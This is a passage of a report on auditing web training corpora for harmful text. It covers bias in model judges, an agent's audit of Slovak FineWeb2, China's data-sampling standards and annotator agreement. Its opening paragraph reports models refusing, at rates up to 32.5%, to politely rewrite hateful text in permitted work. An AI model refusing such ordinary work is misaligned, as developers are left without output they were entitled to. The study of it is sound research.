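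*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often nine models refused to rewrite hateful text politely. On two collections, the models refused between 3% and 20% of the time. On a third, which names many more ethnic, religious and other groups, the highest rate was 32.5%. The researchers suspect that the group names caused the extra refusals, although the collections may differ in other ways. Developers who use a model to rewrite flagged pages, as Maini and colleagues did, have to plan for such refusals. These rates may not apply to judging, because a model that refuses to rewrite an insult may still label it.

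### The word "you"

Yue and Vance found a bias in two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. They had Haiku label 1.25 million comments from news sites and had Sonnet label a sample of them. Several people had already labelled each comment. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

The table shows how often each rater flagged comments that most human raters considered acceptable. The researchers scored each individual human in the comparison against the majority of the other people who rated the same comment.

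| Rater | No "you" in the comment | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

People who write "you" may also be angrier, so the researchers edited the comments to test the effect of the word itself. Changing "you" to "they" in acceptable replies that addressed someone deep in a thread lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%.

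Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because an insult is worse when it is aimed at the reader. Haiku flagged one comment that no human rater called toxic: "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." Many people would agree with Haiku. But the models also react to the pronoun when there is no insult, as in the recommendation to read an article.

Because of this bias, a filter built on Haiku's verdicts would remove too much useful conversational text, such as forum answers, letters and advice, which address the reader far more than encyclopedias do. The figures above imply a precision of about 22% in this test, measured against the human majority. A better prompt or a higher threshold could improve that. When the researchers had Haiku score comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the human raters had, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

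An agreement score would not have revealed the problem. When every judge flagged as many comments as people did, Haiku agreed with the human majority better than Google's Gemma did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). Yet toxicity rose with depth in a thread according to Haiku's verdicts, while it fell slightly according to the human labels. Gemma's verdicts matched the human trend.

Haiku also flagged "you" too often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. Testing only on those conversations would have missed this bias.

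### Dialect, identity and language

The best-known bias in detecting offensive text concerns dialect. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators were less likely to call these tweets offensive when told the probable dialect, which suggests that part of the bias came from the labels.

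Later work shows that this bias persists in some models. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used small classifier gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language and often scored versions in standard English higher.

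Neither experiment tested a judge given a written policy, so they don't show how much dialect bias a current judge has. An auditor could state in the policy that dialect and casual swearing are acceptable, but the results of Alloula and colleagues are a reason to test whether the judge follows that instruction.

Reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted as names for themselves, may be even harder to judge. The same sentence can be friendly or hateful depending on who wrote it, and web pages often have no named author. None of the experiments in this section measured how often judges wrongly flag reclaimed slurs. Earlier models often confused mentioning a slur with using it, but that doesn't give a direct estimate of the error rate for reclaimed slurs.

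A classifier can mistakenly learn to treat a minority group's name as a sign of abuse if its training examples mention the group mostly in abusive text. The C4 blocklist had a similar effect on pages about gay people, although it was a list of words rather than a trained classifier. An auditor can test a judge for this problem by changing only the group's name in a harmless sentence and checking whether the verdict changes.

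In languages with less training text, the greater danger may be missed harm, because a judge can't recognise a threat it doesn't understand. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard gives only indirect evidence of this. On a translated test of general knowledge, the larger model answered 85.3% of questions correctly in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI points out that this does not measure how well the model applies a policy. The gap suggests that the model is more likely to miss harm in Yoruba, but it doesn't give a false negative rate. The names that OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed in Ukrainian and Farsi raise the same concern.

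Explaining unfamiliar terms to model judges can help. When Alloula and colleagues gave their judges short definitions of slang and events that appeared after July 2024, the average F1 on 194 English requests rose by 0.06. Explanations of local terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges had already learned the terms. A glossary might be more useful for a language that models handle less well.

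### When people disagree about the answer

All of these error rates depend on human labels, and people often disagree about what is offensive. In the news comments that Yue and Vance used, most comments had four raters, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters said so. Suppose 30% of readers would call a comment toxic. The chance that at least two of four random raters would do so is 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³, or about 35%, so a judge that always agreed with most readers would be marked wrong on about a third of such comments. With 100 raters per comment, it would almost never be marked wrong on them.

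Human verdicts also depend on how much context raters see, so adding more raters would not settle everything. The original raters saw each comment alone and called 7.2% of one set of replies toxic. A second group, who also saw the comment being answered, called only 1.2% of the same replies toxic. The two groups were different people, which may explain some of the gap, but a remark can easily look like an insult until one reads what prompted it. A model judge that reads a document in pieces may have the same problem.

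Labels also depend on who the raters are. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a second experiment by Sap and colleagues, from 2022, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Kath and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which people prone to putting themselves down labelled many more messages harmful than others did. GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted a rater's labels slightly better when given information about the rater's personality, with F1 rising by 1.5% to 4.4%.

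The judges in *Safer or Luckier?* agreed with the majority of three trained annotators on only 62% to 71% of comparisons. The annotators had detailed guidelines that the judges were not given, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

Scoring judges against the majority of human raters makes practical sense because a filter has to keep or remove each document, so the auditor needs one answer. Taking a majority also removes many careless mistakes. When applying a written policy means answering a factual question, such as whether a page gives a private person's address, a rater who disagrees has often just misread the page.

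The case for keeping individual votes is strongest for hate and abuse. Suppose ten raters read a joke about a minority, and only the three who belong to that minority call it hateful. The majority label is "acceptable", so a model judge that flags the joke loses marks. Yet those three raters may have understood the joke best, and the label leaves out their view. The vote would split the same way if three random raters misread a page, so the auditor also needs to know who cast each vote.

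Both arguments can apply in the same audit, because a developer can use the majority label for factual rules and keep the individual votes for judgements of offence. Unlike a majority label, the individual votes also let the developer remove any text that at least 30% of raters call hateful, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

Disagreement among human raters doesn't explain every disagreement between people and a model judge. Yue and Vance varied the share of raters needed to count a comment as toxic from 30% to 80%, and Haiku and Sonnet overestimated the toxicity of deeper comments at every setting. Among comments that no rater had called toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without the word "you" and 42.9% of those that used it four or more times.

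## An agent's audit of the Slovak web corpus FineWeb2

Most of the filters described so far classify each document. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) instead used an agent, a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, to search 26.5 million Slovak documents for systematic defects. The agent wrote a short database rule for each defect it found. The rules run without a language model and scan the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds.

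The documents are the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a web collection covering more than a thousand languages other than English. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built the collection from Common Crawl with one automatic pipeline. It drops addresses on a list of adult sites, identifies each document's language, removes near-duplicates and applies quality rules, such as limits on repeated words. Many of its thresholds are set separately for each language, but its developers could test the results on only 14 languages, none of them Slovak.

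### What it costs to judge every document

Šuppa and colleagues also measured the cost of having the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, classify every document. It came to $3.42 per thousand documents, even though the model saw only 400 characters of each. One pass over the corpus would cost about $90,000, or $12,000 without the overhead of the coding software they used to run the model. The three agent runs cost $2.21 to $2.84 each.

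This comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the $90,000 would pay for a verdict on every document, while an agent run produces two to four rules about patterns the agent happened to find. The rules are also fast because they reuse information other software had already computed for each document, such as a count of obscene words.

Few developers would pay for a full pass. *SALUTE* (2026), which adapts language models for defence work, instead uses label distillation, training a small classifier on 15,000 passages scored by a group of model judges. At the Slovak price, 15,000 verdicts would cost about $51, plus the cost of running the classifier. Distillation would have been a fairer comparison, but Šuppa and colleagues didn't make it.

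### From a suspicion to a rule

The agent has eleven tools. Some count things, such as how many documents each website contributes or how a group of documents grows from one crawl to the next. Counting does not use up any of the agent's 300 permitted readings, but each document that the agent samples, opens or finds by a text search uses one. The text is available for only one document in 13. Other tools measure how much of the corpus a proposed rule selects and draw a sample of the selected documents.

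The agent is prompted to look for systematic faults that make documents "wrong, misleading, or unusable" as part of a Slovak corpus. It isn't given any particular fault to look for, so it has to come up with its own suspicions. It is also instructed to look for evidence against each suspicion and to check a rule on real documents before saving it.

In the first run, the agent counted the pages on Firebase, a hosting service where anyone can put up a site for free. It read a sample, then tested a rule that selects all of them. After 162 readings, it saved the rule with the share of the corpus affected, example documents and a note on what the rule might wrongly select.

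Each saved rule becomes a test for later versions of the corpus. The test fails if the share of matching documents rises above 1.2 times its original value. A developer can also use the rule to list documents to delete.

### The seven findings

The three runs produced seven distinct rules. In the last column, a native speaker judged whether documents selected by each rule were defective.

| Finding | What the rule selects | Share of corpus | Defective |
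|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm | Any page on Firebase | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam | Pages with 3 or more obscene words | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam | The same, except on Slovak or Czech domains | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Adult spam | Pages with more than 5 obscene words | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Czech or mixed text | Pages that three language detectors call Czech | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| Czech text | The same, without the content farm | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
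| Translated health articles | Addresses beginning with "slo." | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |

The content farm has 1.4 million pages on 2,851 sites, many with names like "how to get rich" in Slovak followed by random letters. Software stitched the pages together from scraped fragments about finance, news and other subjects. The pages are long, so they contain 12.3% of the words in the corpus. In one crawl from early 2023, they made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents.

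The farm passed the earlier filters because its pages look like Slovak and are not near-copies of each other. Stricter settings would not have helped. When Šuppa and colleagues tightened the limits on language and duplication, 86.6% of the farm still passed, compared with 52% of the other documents.

The adult spam consists of strings of pornographic search terms on throwaway domains. Some of the domains have names that could belong to a person or an ordinary company, which is probably why the list of adult sites missed them. All three rules count matches with a list of obscene words, so the agent reinvented the blocklist with a higher threshold than C4's. The threshold works well on this corpus because most pages with that many matches are spam. The invented notice about a sex-education evening contained four matches, so the first rule could catch a Slovak version.

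The two Czech rules differ only in whether they include the content farm. Farm pages can count as defective in any language, which may be why the rule that includes them scores higher. About half of the documents selected by the other rule were acceptable. A likely reason, which an agent in a pilot run had noticed, is that all three detectors mistake informal Slovak typed without accents for Czech. That agent lowered its estimate of a similar rule's precision to 50%.

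### Mostly junk, with little about harm

Most of these findings concern junk or mislabelled language rather than ethical risk. Only the adult spam clearly overlaps with what an ethical audit looks for, and the annotator judged whether those pages were usable Slovak text without assessing whether they were harmful. The health articles could mislead a patient, but nobody checked their medical claims. The prompt asked about the quality of a Slovak corpus, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would find hateful or private text if asked to.

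The method should carry over best to harm that clusters. If a website publishes the home addresses of private people, or thousands of pages copy the same leaked customer list, an agent could recognise the pattern from a few examples and write a rule for the rest. The method would be much less useful for the post about Marta. All seven rules rely on metadata, such as a document's web address or detected language, which doesn't distinguish her neighbour's post from any other on the forum.

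Random sampling can also easily miss rare harms. If one document in 1,000 discloses something private, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including such a document (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). An agent can improve those odds by searching for phrases typical of such disclosures, but it must first think of the phrases to search for.

A separate $8.17 run with the more capable Claude Opus 5 came closer to a privacy audit. The agent's findings included documents in which FineWeb2's software had replaced email addresses with placeholders. Šuppa and colleagues found placeholders in 3.74% of the documents they sampled and a surviving email address in 0.009%. At that rate, about 2,400 documents in the whole corpus would still contain an address.

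### What the human labels support

The native speaker saw each document without its web address or the reason for its selection, and labelled its language and usefulness. A document counted as defective if it was mostly Czech, an even mixture, in another language, or junk. Two of the 25 random documents included for comparison were defective. Šuppa and colleagues accepted a rule if at least half of its labelled documents were defective, and six of the seven rules passed.

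The researchers had drawn 358 documents for this check, but the annotator labeled only 255 over two sessions, and the rest were dropped. Each agent rule therefore has between 12 and 21 labels, all from one person, so the margins of error are wide. For the content farm, the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 88%.

A pass mark of 50% is also low for a rule that deletes text. The annotator would have kept five of the 19 Firebase pages, which corresponds to about 370,000 pages in the full corpus. Some of these may be farm pages that open with a readable fragment, while others may be ordinary websites. Deleting everything the seven rules select would remove 6.1% of the documents and 16.3% of the words.

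The one rejected finding may have been correct. The agent had concluded that hundreds of apparently hijacked sites were publishing the same health articles, machine-translated from Russian. Part of its evidence was Russian words in the web addresses, which the annotator couldn't see. The annotator's guidelines also accepted a decent translation as useful text. So the labels show that most of these articles read as usable Slovak, as the agent had also said, but they don't test where the articles came from.

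The guidelines also changed between the two sessions. The later version added that a page in fluent Slovak is still junk if it exists only to place links, keywords or advertising. The annotator had labelled 12 of the 14 health articles before that change, and afterwards reviewed those labels but did not label the articles again from scratch.

A language model proposed the final verdict on each rule, and the annotator accepted them without deliberating on each one, so this step added little independent scrutiny. That probably did little harm here, because rules with enough labels passed or failed based on a fixed 50% threshold, and a person assigned those labels.

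The check measured precision but not recall, and the Opus 5 run suggests that the rules may have missed a lot of suspect text. Opus 5 proposed two more groups of suspect websites, with about 900,000 and 470,000 documents, but nobody has labelled them.

### A simple sample did as well

Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model 300 documents chosen by a fixed method, to find out what the agent's tools added. Without tools, the model saw the start of each document and proposed rules. The table shows how many rules human labels supported.

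| How the documents were chosen | Supported rules | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | $1.22 |
| Lowest confidence that the text is Slovak | 4 | $1.03 |
| Language detectors disagree | 2 | $1.16 |
| Most near-duplicates | 2 | $1.06 |
| By the agent, first run | 2 | $2.21 |
| By the agent, second run | 3 | $2.84 |
| By the agent, third run | 3 | $2.45 |

The best sample led to more supported rules than any agent run, at less than half the cost. However, one of its four rules, for English text, passed with four defective documents out of seven, so one different label would have put the sample level with the two better agent runs. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to think that the agent finds more defects than a well-chosen sample does.

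The content farm was easy to find by sampling, since 300 random documents contain about 16 of its pages. Only the agent runs found adult-spam rules that the labels directly supported, but a simple method would also have led to the spam. When the researchers ranked documents by number of obscene words, the top 300 were all part of the adult spam, though they didn't give that sample to the model. The fixed samples also turned up a smaller adult site network and an advertising widget that the three agent runs missed.

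Šuppa and colleagues argue that the agent has an advantage because it provides each rule with an exact count, a check on sampled documents and an explanation of why the earlier filters failed. The exact count is weak evidence of an advantage, because anyone can get it by running the rule, as Šuppa and colleagues did for the fixed samples. The checks and explanations are more useful, since a person would otherwise have to do that work.

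The agents may also have stopped too early, since they used only 173 to 197 of their 300 readings. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in agents choosing training examples for a model that handles images and text. Most of the agents matched or came close to published selection methods within ten attempts, but they mainly adjusted one approach, for instance by changing how many examples came from each source. They explored more when the researchers required them to adapt a published method at every attempt. A similar requirement might make an auditing agent look further.

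### Rules that go out of date

The rules selected similar shares of a separate set of 28,720 Slovak documents that the agent had never seen, so they aren't specific to the text it read. The rules are less reliable over time. The content farm was almost absent before 2022, and adult spam fell from 0.53% of the older crawls to 0.06% of the eight newest. If the farm's owners moved it to another hosting service, the test would pass while the same junk stayed in the corpus.

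A test can also pass wrongly when information is missing. The audited copy of the corpus came with extra language labels and a count of obscene words, which the original FineWeb2 lacks. Five of the seven rules need these fields. When they are missing, the software reports those rules as unmeasurable, because reporting zero matches would make the corpus look clean.

### Searching the full text

In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) instead built a search index for 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb2 in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. The index lists where each word occurs. Exact-phrase searches took less than a fifth of a second on average in German, French and Italian. Searches that allow for misspellings averaged about 3.5 seconds in German.

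The index covers the text of every document in those collections, while the Slovak agent could search only one in 13. But users have to supply the search terms, and Altemir Marinas and colleagues used lists of slurs and a list of misinformation phrases written by ChatGPT. They also tried some of these terms on English educational pages. Of the five highest-ranked exact matches for "vaccines cause autism", only one clearly promoted the claim, while the others denied it or concerned court cases about it. A search for "transtrenders", a derogatory word for some transgender people, also brought up an investment firm called Transtrend.

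An agent with access to such an index could check a suspicion against the full text, but would still have to read some of the matches.

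## China's sampling rules for training data

Most developers decide for themselves how thoroughly to check a corpus, but in China official standards set a minimum. Companies must register the chatbots they offer if these could influence public opinion, and the standards that support registration cover searching the training data for 29 kinds of unwanted text, filtering it and testing a random sample.

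*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, SAC/TC260, requires two checks of training data. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must pass. Software must also check at least 10% of the data, with a pass rate of at least 98%.

That document became the basis for a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is the current version, though it is unclear whether the committee formally withdrew the earlier document. A companion standard that took effect on the same day, GB/T 45652-2025, adds detail on training data. This is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security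 specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). The three documents share the figures but give them different weight:

| Document | Status of the sampling test | What the 4,000 items come from |
|---|---|---|
| TC260-003 | Requirement | The whole corpus |
| GB/T 45654 | Reference method in an annex | Each type of data, such as text or images |
| GB/T 45652 | Evaluation method in the main text | The whole corpus |

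GB/T standards are formally recommendations, but a company that wants to register a chatbot has good reason to follow GB/T 45654. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated it, questions whether regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing models quickly.

### What counts as unwanted

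The standards list 31 risks in five groups. The first four groups, with 29 risks, make up what they call "illegal and unhealthy information".

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
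| Violating people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, damaging a reputation |
| Unsuitable for sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate medical information |

Someone reading a page can recognise an ethnic insult, but usually can't tell whether the page infringes a copyright or discloses a trade secret. The list also has no entry for knowledge about weapons. TC260-003 contained a separate instruction for developers to watch for the risk that AI could help create biological or chemical weapons, but GB/T 45654 omits it.

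### Checking sources and filtering

Before collecting data, a developer has to check a random sample from each source and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is unwanted. After collection, the developer checks another sample against the same limit. The developer can check samples manually, with keyword searches or with classifiers. The standards don't specify a sample size.

A source can be a single website, a data supplier or an entire open dataset. If a crawl of millions of websites counts as one source, a site devoted to hatred can pass, because the 5% limit applies to the average across the whole crawl. Developers have a reason to count this way, because GB/T 45652 requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, which allows at most 100 sources of text in any one language.

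Developers then have to filter all the data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, cover the first two groups of risks and be updated weekly. The classifiers should cover all 31 risks. GB/T 45654 defines a classifier broadly enough to include a model judge.

None of the three documents sets a minimum precision or recall for these tools. They also don't limit how much acceptable text the tools may remove, so a developer can meet the sampling rules by deleting far too much. The rules for finished chatbots do set a similar limit, allowing a chatbot to refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health.

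### What 4,000 items can show

The test allows 160 failures among 4,000 items. If exactly 160 fail, the estimated pass rate is 96%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. The size of the corpus hardly affects this margin. If the checkers make no mistakes, a corpus has these chances of passing:

| Unwanted share of the corpus | Expected failures | Chance of passing |
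|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | Over 99.9% |
| 4% | 160 | About half |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

The test can therefore reliably distinguish a corpus with 3% unwanted text from one with 5%. But the limit is loose, since 4% of 400 million documents is 16 million. Even raw Common Crawl text would come close to passing under Microsoft's categories, since GPT-4o flagged 4.1% of it as toxic. A larger share might count as unwanted under the Chinese list, which is broader.

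Even if every item in a sample of 4,000 passes, the corpus could still contain a lot of harmful text. If 0.075% of the corpus is unwanted, the sample has about a 5% chance of containing none of it (0.99925⁴⁰⁰⁰). The unwanted share could therefore be as high as about 0.075%, or 300,000 documents in a corpus of 400 million.

This test would mostly miss rare but severe harms. Suppose that 1,000 of the 400 million documents explain how to make a nerve agent. The sample would have about a 1% chance of including one of them, and that document would count as one of the 160 permitted failures, the same as a rude remark about people from another province. Even fairly common dangerous text could pass. Llama classified just under 1% of the documents in O'Brien and colleagues' main training set as sensitive biology. That share would produce only about 40 failures, even if the Chinese list covered sensitive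 biology.

Smaller languages also get little scrutiny. If 0.5% of the text is in Tibetan, the sample will contain about 20 Tibetan items, and all of them could fail without using up much of the allowance. Sampling each language separately would help. The standards don't define an "item", though the definition affects the result. If a 100-page book has one bad page, that is one failure out of one when each book is an item, but one out of 100 when each page is.

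GB/T 45654 treats personal information much more strictly. In a separate check of 4,000 items, the corpus fails if even one contains personal information without the person's consent or another legal basis. If 0.1% of items broke this rule, the corpus would have only about a 2% chance of passing, but rarer violations could still get through. About 0.009% of documents in the Slovak corpus still contain email addresses, and if each address were a violation, that corpus would pass about 70% of the time.

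### What the machine check adds

Checking 10% of a corpus with software makes sampling error negligible, but the software can still misclassify documents. Suppose 10% of the documents are unwanted and a classifier finds only one in six of them, with no false alarms. It flags about 1.7% of the documents it checks, so the corpus passes. A tool that misses most unwanted text can therefore make the test easier to pass. False alarms can have the opposite effect, since a clean corpus fails if the classifier wrongly flags 3% of it.

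Developers can also use the same tools for filtering and testing, and TC260-003 describes classifiers as serving both purposes. If a developer deletes everything a classifier flags and then runs it again at the same threshold, it will flag almost nothing, however much it missed the first time. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist test had a similar flaw. Only the check by people can reveal such misses. In the corpus with 10% unwanted text, about 400 of the 4,000 items they check would fail. But TC260-003 lets companies do the whole assessment themselves.

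### Spam in Chinese web corpora

*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) shows how common spam is on the Chinese web. Much of this spam comes from pornography and gambling sites. Researchers had already found similar spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and users had reported them in the output of OpenAI's coding tool.

The team first trains a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, on a small sample of the corpus, usually between 0.2% and 2%. The tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with small units such as single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. If the phrase 在线观看 ("watch online") is very common in the sample, BPE might join 在 and 线, then 观 and 看, and finally the two halves into a single token. The team can therefore find frequent spam phrases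 in the list of tokens without guessing them in advance.

A language model, GLM-4-32B, then reads web search results about each token and assigns it to one of six categories. The search results help because spammers often use innocent words. The Chinese for "Philippines" and a phrase the researchers translate as "apply for a PhD" are harmless separately, but together they name a gambling brand. The team then adds up how often the tokens in each category occur. This saves computation because the model classifies each token once instead of reading every document.

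The table shows some of the results. OSCAR and mC4 are multilingual web collections, and WuDao is a curated Chinese corpus.

| Chinese text from | All spam categories | Pornography | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.4% | 76.1% | 0.6% |
| mC4 | 25.4% | 0.3% | 23.2% |
| WuDao | 0.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Common Crawl, 2024 | 34.8% | 28.0% | 1.5% |
| Common Crawl, 2026 | 79.5% | 68.7% | 0.2% |

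These are shares of tokens with at least three Chinese characters. Many everyday Chinese words have only one or two, so the count leaves out much ordinary text but keeps long spam phrases. The last row therefore doesn't mean that four in five Chinese pages are spam. Each year's figure also comes from the start of a single monthly crawl, so some of the change between years may reflect which sites that part contained.

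The lowest figures are also uncertain because five curated corpora scored below 1%, while GLM-4-32B misclassified 2.7% of the tokens in its own test. Much of the supposed spam in these corpora consists of odd fragments, such as one meaning "one's own little". The small differences between the corpora may be due to classification errors.

The audit can't show whether any corpus would pass the official test, because it doesn't count documents and some of its categories, such as online games, aren't on the official list. But if pornographic pages were even roughly as common as these figures suggest, people checking 4,000 random items would notice them. The audit also shows that a keyword list can go out of date quickly. On average, only about 20% of the pornographic tokens found across two successive years of Common Crawl appeared in both. Updating the list weekly should help, as would including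 short fragments that recur in many longer phrases.

BPE finds only phrases that occur often, so this method also misses rare harms. Zhang, Tang and colleagues did not try to measure toxicity, political bias or personal information, which usually have to be judged from a whole sentence or record.

### Who decides what is sensitive

The Chinese list of risks includes both harming the national image and promoting terrorism. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of a draft of the companion standard, CSET points out that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A model judge given such a policy could flag an accurate history of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and an auditor using the same policy would count the flag as correct. Precision and recall measure only how well a judge applies a policy, so they can't show whether the policy is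 good.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe are also tools for censorship. Keyword filters can remove particular facts or events from training data, and classifiers can remove whole viewpoints, which better language models make easier. Few organisations can afford to filter a corpus and train a large model on it, but a model trained this way can't repeat the removed information unless someone supplies it later. The censorship can also spread to other developers' models. They cite research in which Western models gave censored answers in Simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the Chinese government's influence on the available training text.

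They don't conclude that developers should stop using these methods, because models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful people at everyone else's expense. By that standard, a developer can justify removing instructions for making a nerve agent but can't justify removing the history of a massacre.

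Ball and Hackemann argue that whether courts in democracies can stop abuses depends on a strong rule of law and on the state's ability to check what developers have done. In the United States, they add, the constitution might even protect a company that slants its own model. Some people may still think the danger exaggerated, since governments can censor AI in other ways, such as banning foreign models.

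The objection is sound, but it applies to every filter. Microsoft's category of ideological harm also depends on somebody's judgement, and leaving a corpus unfiltered would expose people like Marta. Ball and Hackemann propose more openness about how developers shape their models, independent tests for suppressed information, and competition between models. China publishes its list of risks, while many developers elsewhere disclose little about their filters. But the list includes a vague entry, "other content prohibited by laws", and the standards don't require companies to publish their keywords.

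The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure instead of limiting the share of harmful text in training data. Most developers of general-purpose models must document how they selected and filtered their data, and all of them must publish a summary of its content.

If a developer also published the policy it gave to a model judge, researchers could run that judge on accurate accounts of disputed events and count how many it would delete.

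## How to check an audit against human review

China's standards specify how many items people must read, but not how they should judge them or what else an auditor can learn from their verdicts. To see how a fuller check works, suppose a model judge has screened a million documents and flagged 20,000. The auditor wants to know how many of the flags are right and how much harmful text is still in the corpus.

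### Write the policy, then label blind

The annotators need the same written policy as the judge. Otherwise, some of their disagreements with the judge will look like errors but come from the difference in rules. A few people should first try the policy on about 100 documents and discuss every disagreement. They might find that the policy is unclear on whether an anonymous post about depression is private. The auditor then rewrites the rule and keeps those documents out of the test, along with any used to tune the judge's prompt.

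Several people then label each test document independently. Two may be enough for a factual question, such as whether a page gives a private person's address. Hate and abuse need at least three labelers, preferably more, because people often disagree about them.

Annotators should label blind, without seeing the judge's verdict, its score or each other's answers. Mixing flagged and unflagged documents in random order keeps them from guessing the verdict and helps them stay alert, which is hard when nearly every page is harmless. They should still see any context the policy depends on, such as the web addresses that the annotator of the Slovak corpus lacked.

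### How a model's verdict sways reviewers

Human review is a better check on an audit when reviewers label the text without seeing the judge's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 people and more than 7,000 labels on subjective questions about text. People who saw a language model's suggestions worked no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Language models also appeared more accurate when scored against these assisted labels than against labels people had given unaided.

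Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The size of the effect may differ for people reviewing web pages.

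Even moderate deference to the judge's verdicts can distort an audit. Suppose 100 of 500 sampled flags are wrong, and reviewers who see the verdicts accept 30 of the wrong ones. The judge's measured precision would then be 86%, when its true precision on the sample is 80%.

Reviewers can still benefit from reading the judge's explanation after giving their own answer. The auditor should record their answers from before and after they read it, and use the first to measure errors. The second can help settle a dispute, because the judge's explanation sometimes includes a detail that people overlooked.

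### Measuring agreement

The auditor next checks whether the annotators agree with each other. If they can't apply the policy consistently, their labels are a poor standard for the judge. Suppose annotators A and B label the same 200 documents:

| | B: harmful | B: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 30 | 12 |
| A: acceptable | 8 | 150 |

They agree on 180 documents, or 90%. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement that chance would produce:

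κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A calls 21% of the documents harmful and B calls 19% harmful. If they had labeled documents at random, at those rates, both would have said "harmful" for 0.21 × 0.19 = 4% of the documents and "acceptable" for 0.79 × 0.81 = 64%. So pₑ is 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

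Kappa depends on how common harm is. If A and B had agreed on flagging only four documents, and each had flagged ten that the other did not, they would still agree on 90% of documents, but kappa would be 0.23. A low kappa on a random sample of web text can therefore reflect the rarity of harm as well as careless labelling. It helps to also measure agreement on a set with many harmful and borderline documents.

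Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who label the same documents, while alpha works with any number of annotators, even if each has labelled only some of the documents. Alpha can also count a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. It estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels together, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own rates, so alpha is slightly lower when one annotator is stricter than the other. For A and B, who are about equally strict, alpha is also 0.69.

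Neither formula sets a minimum acceptable level of agreement. When agreement is low, the auditor has to read the disputed documents to find out whether the policy is unclear, an annotator is careless or people see the matter differently.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged text

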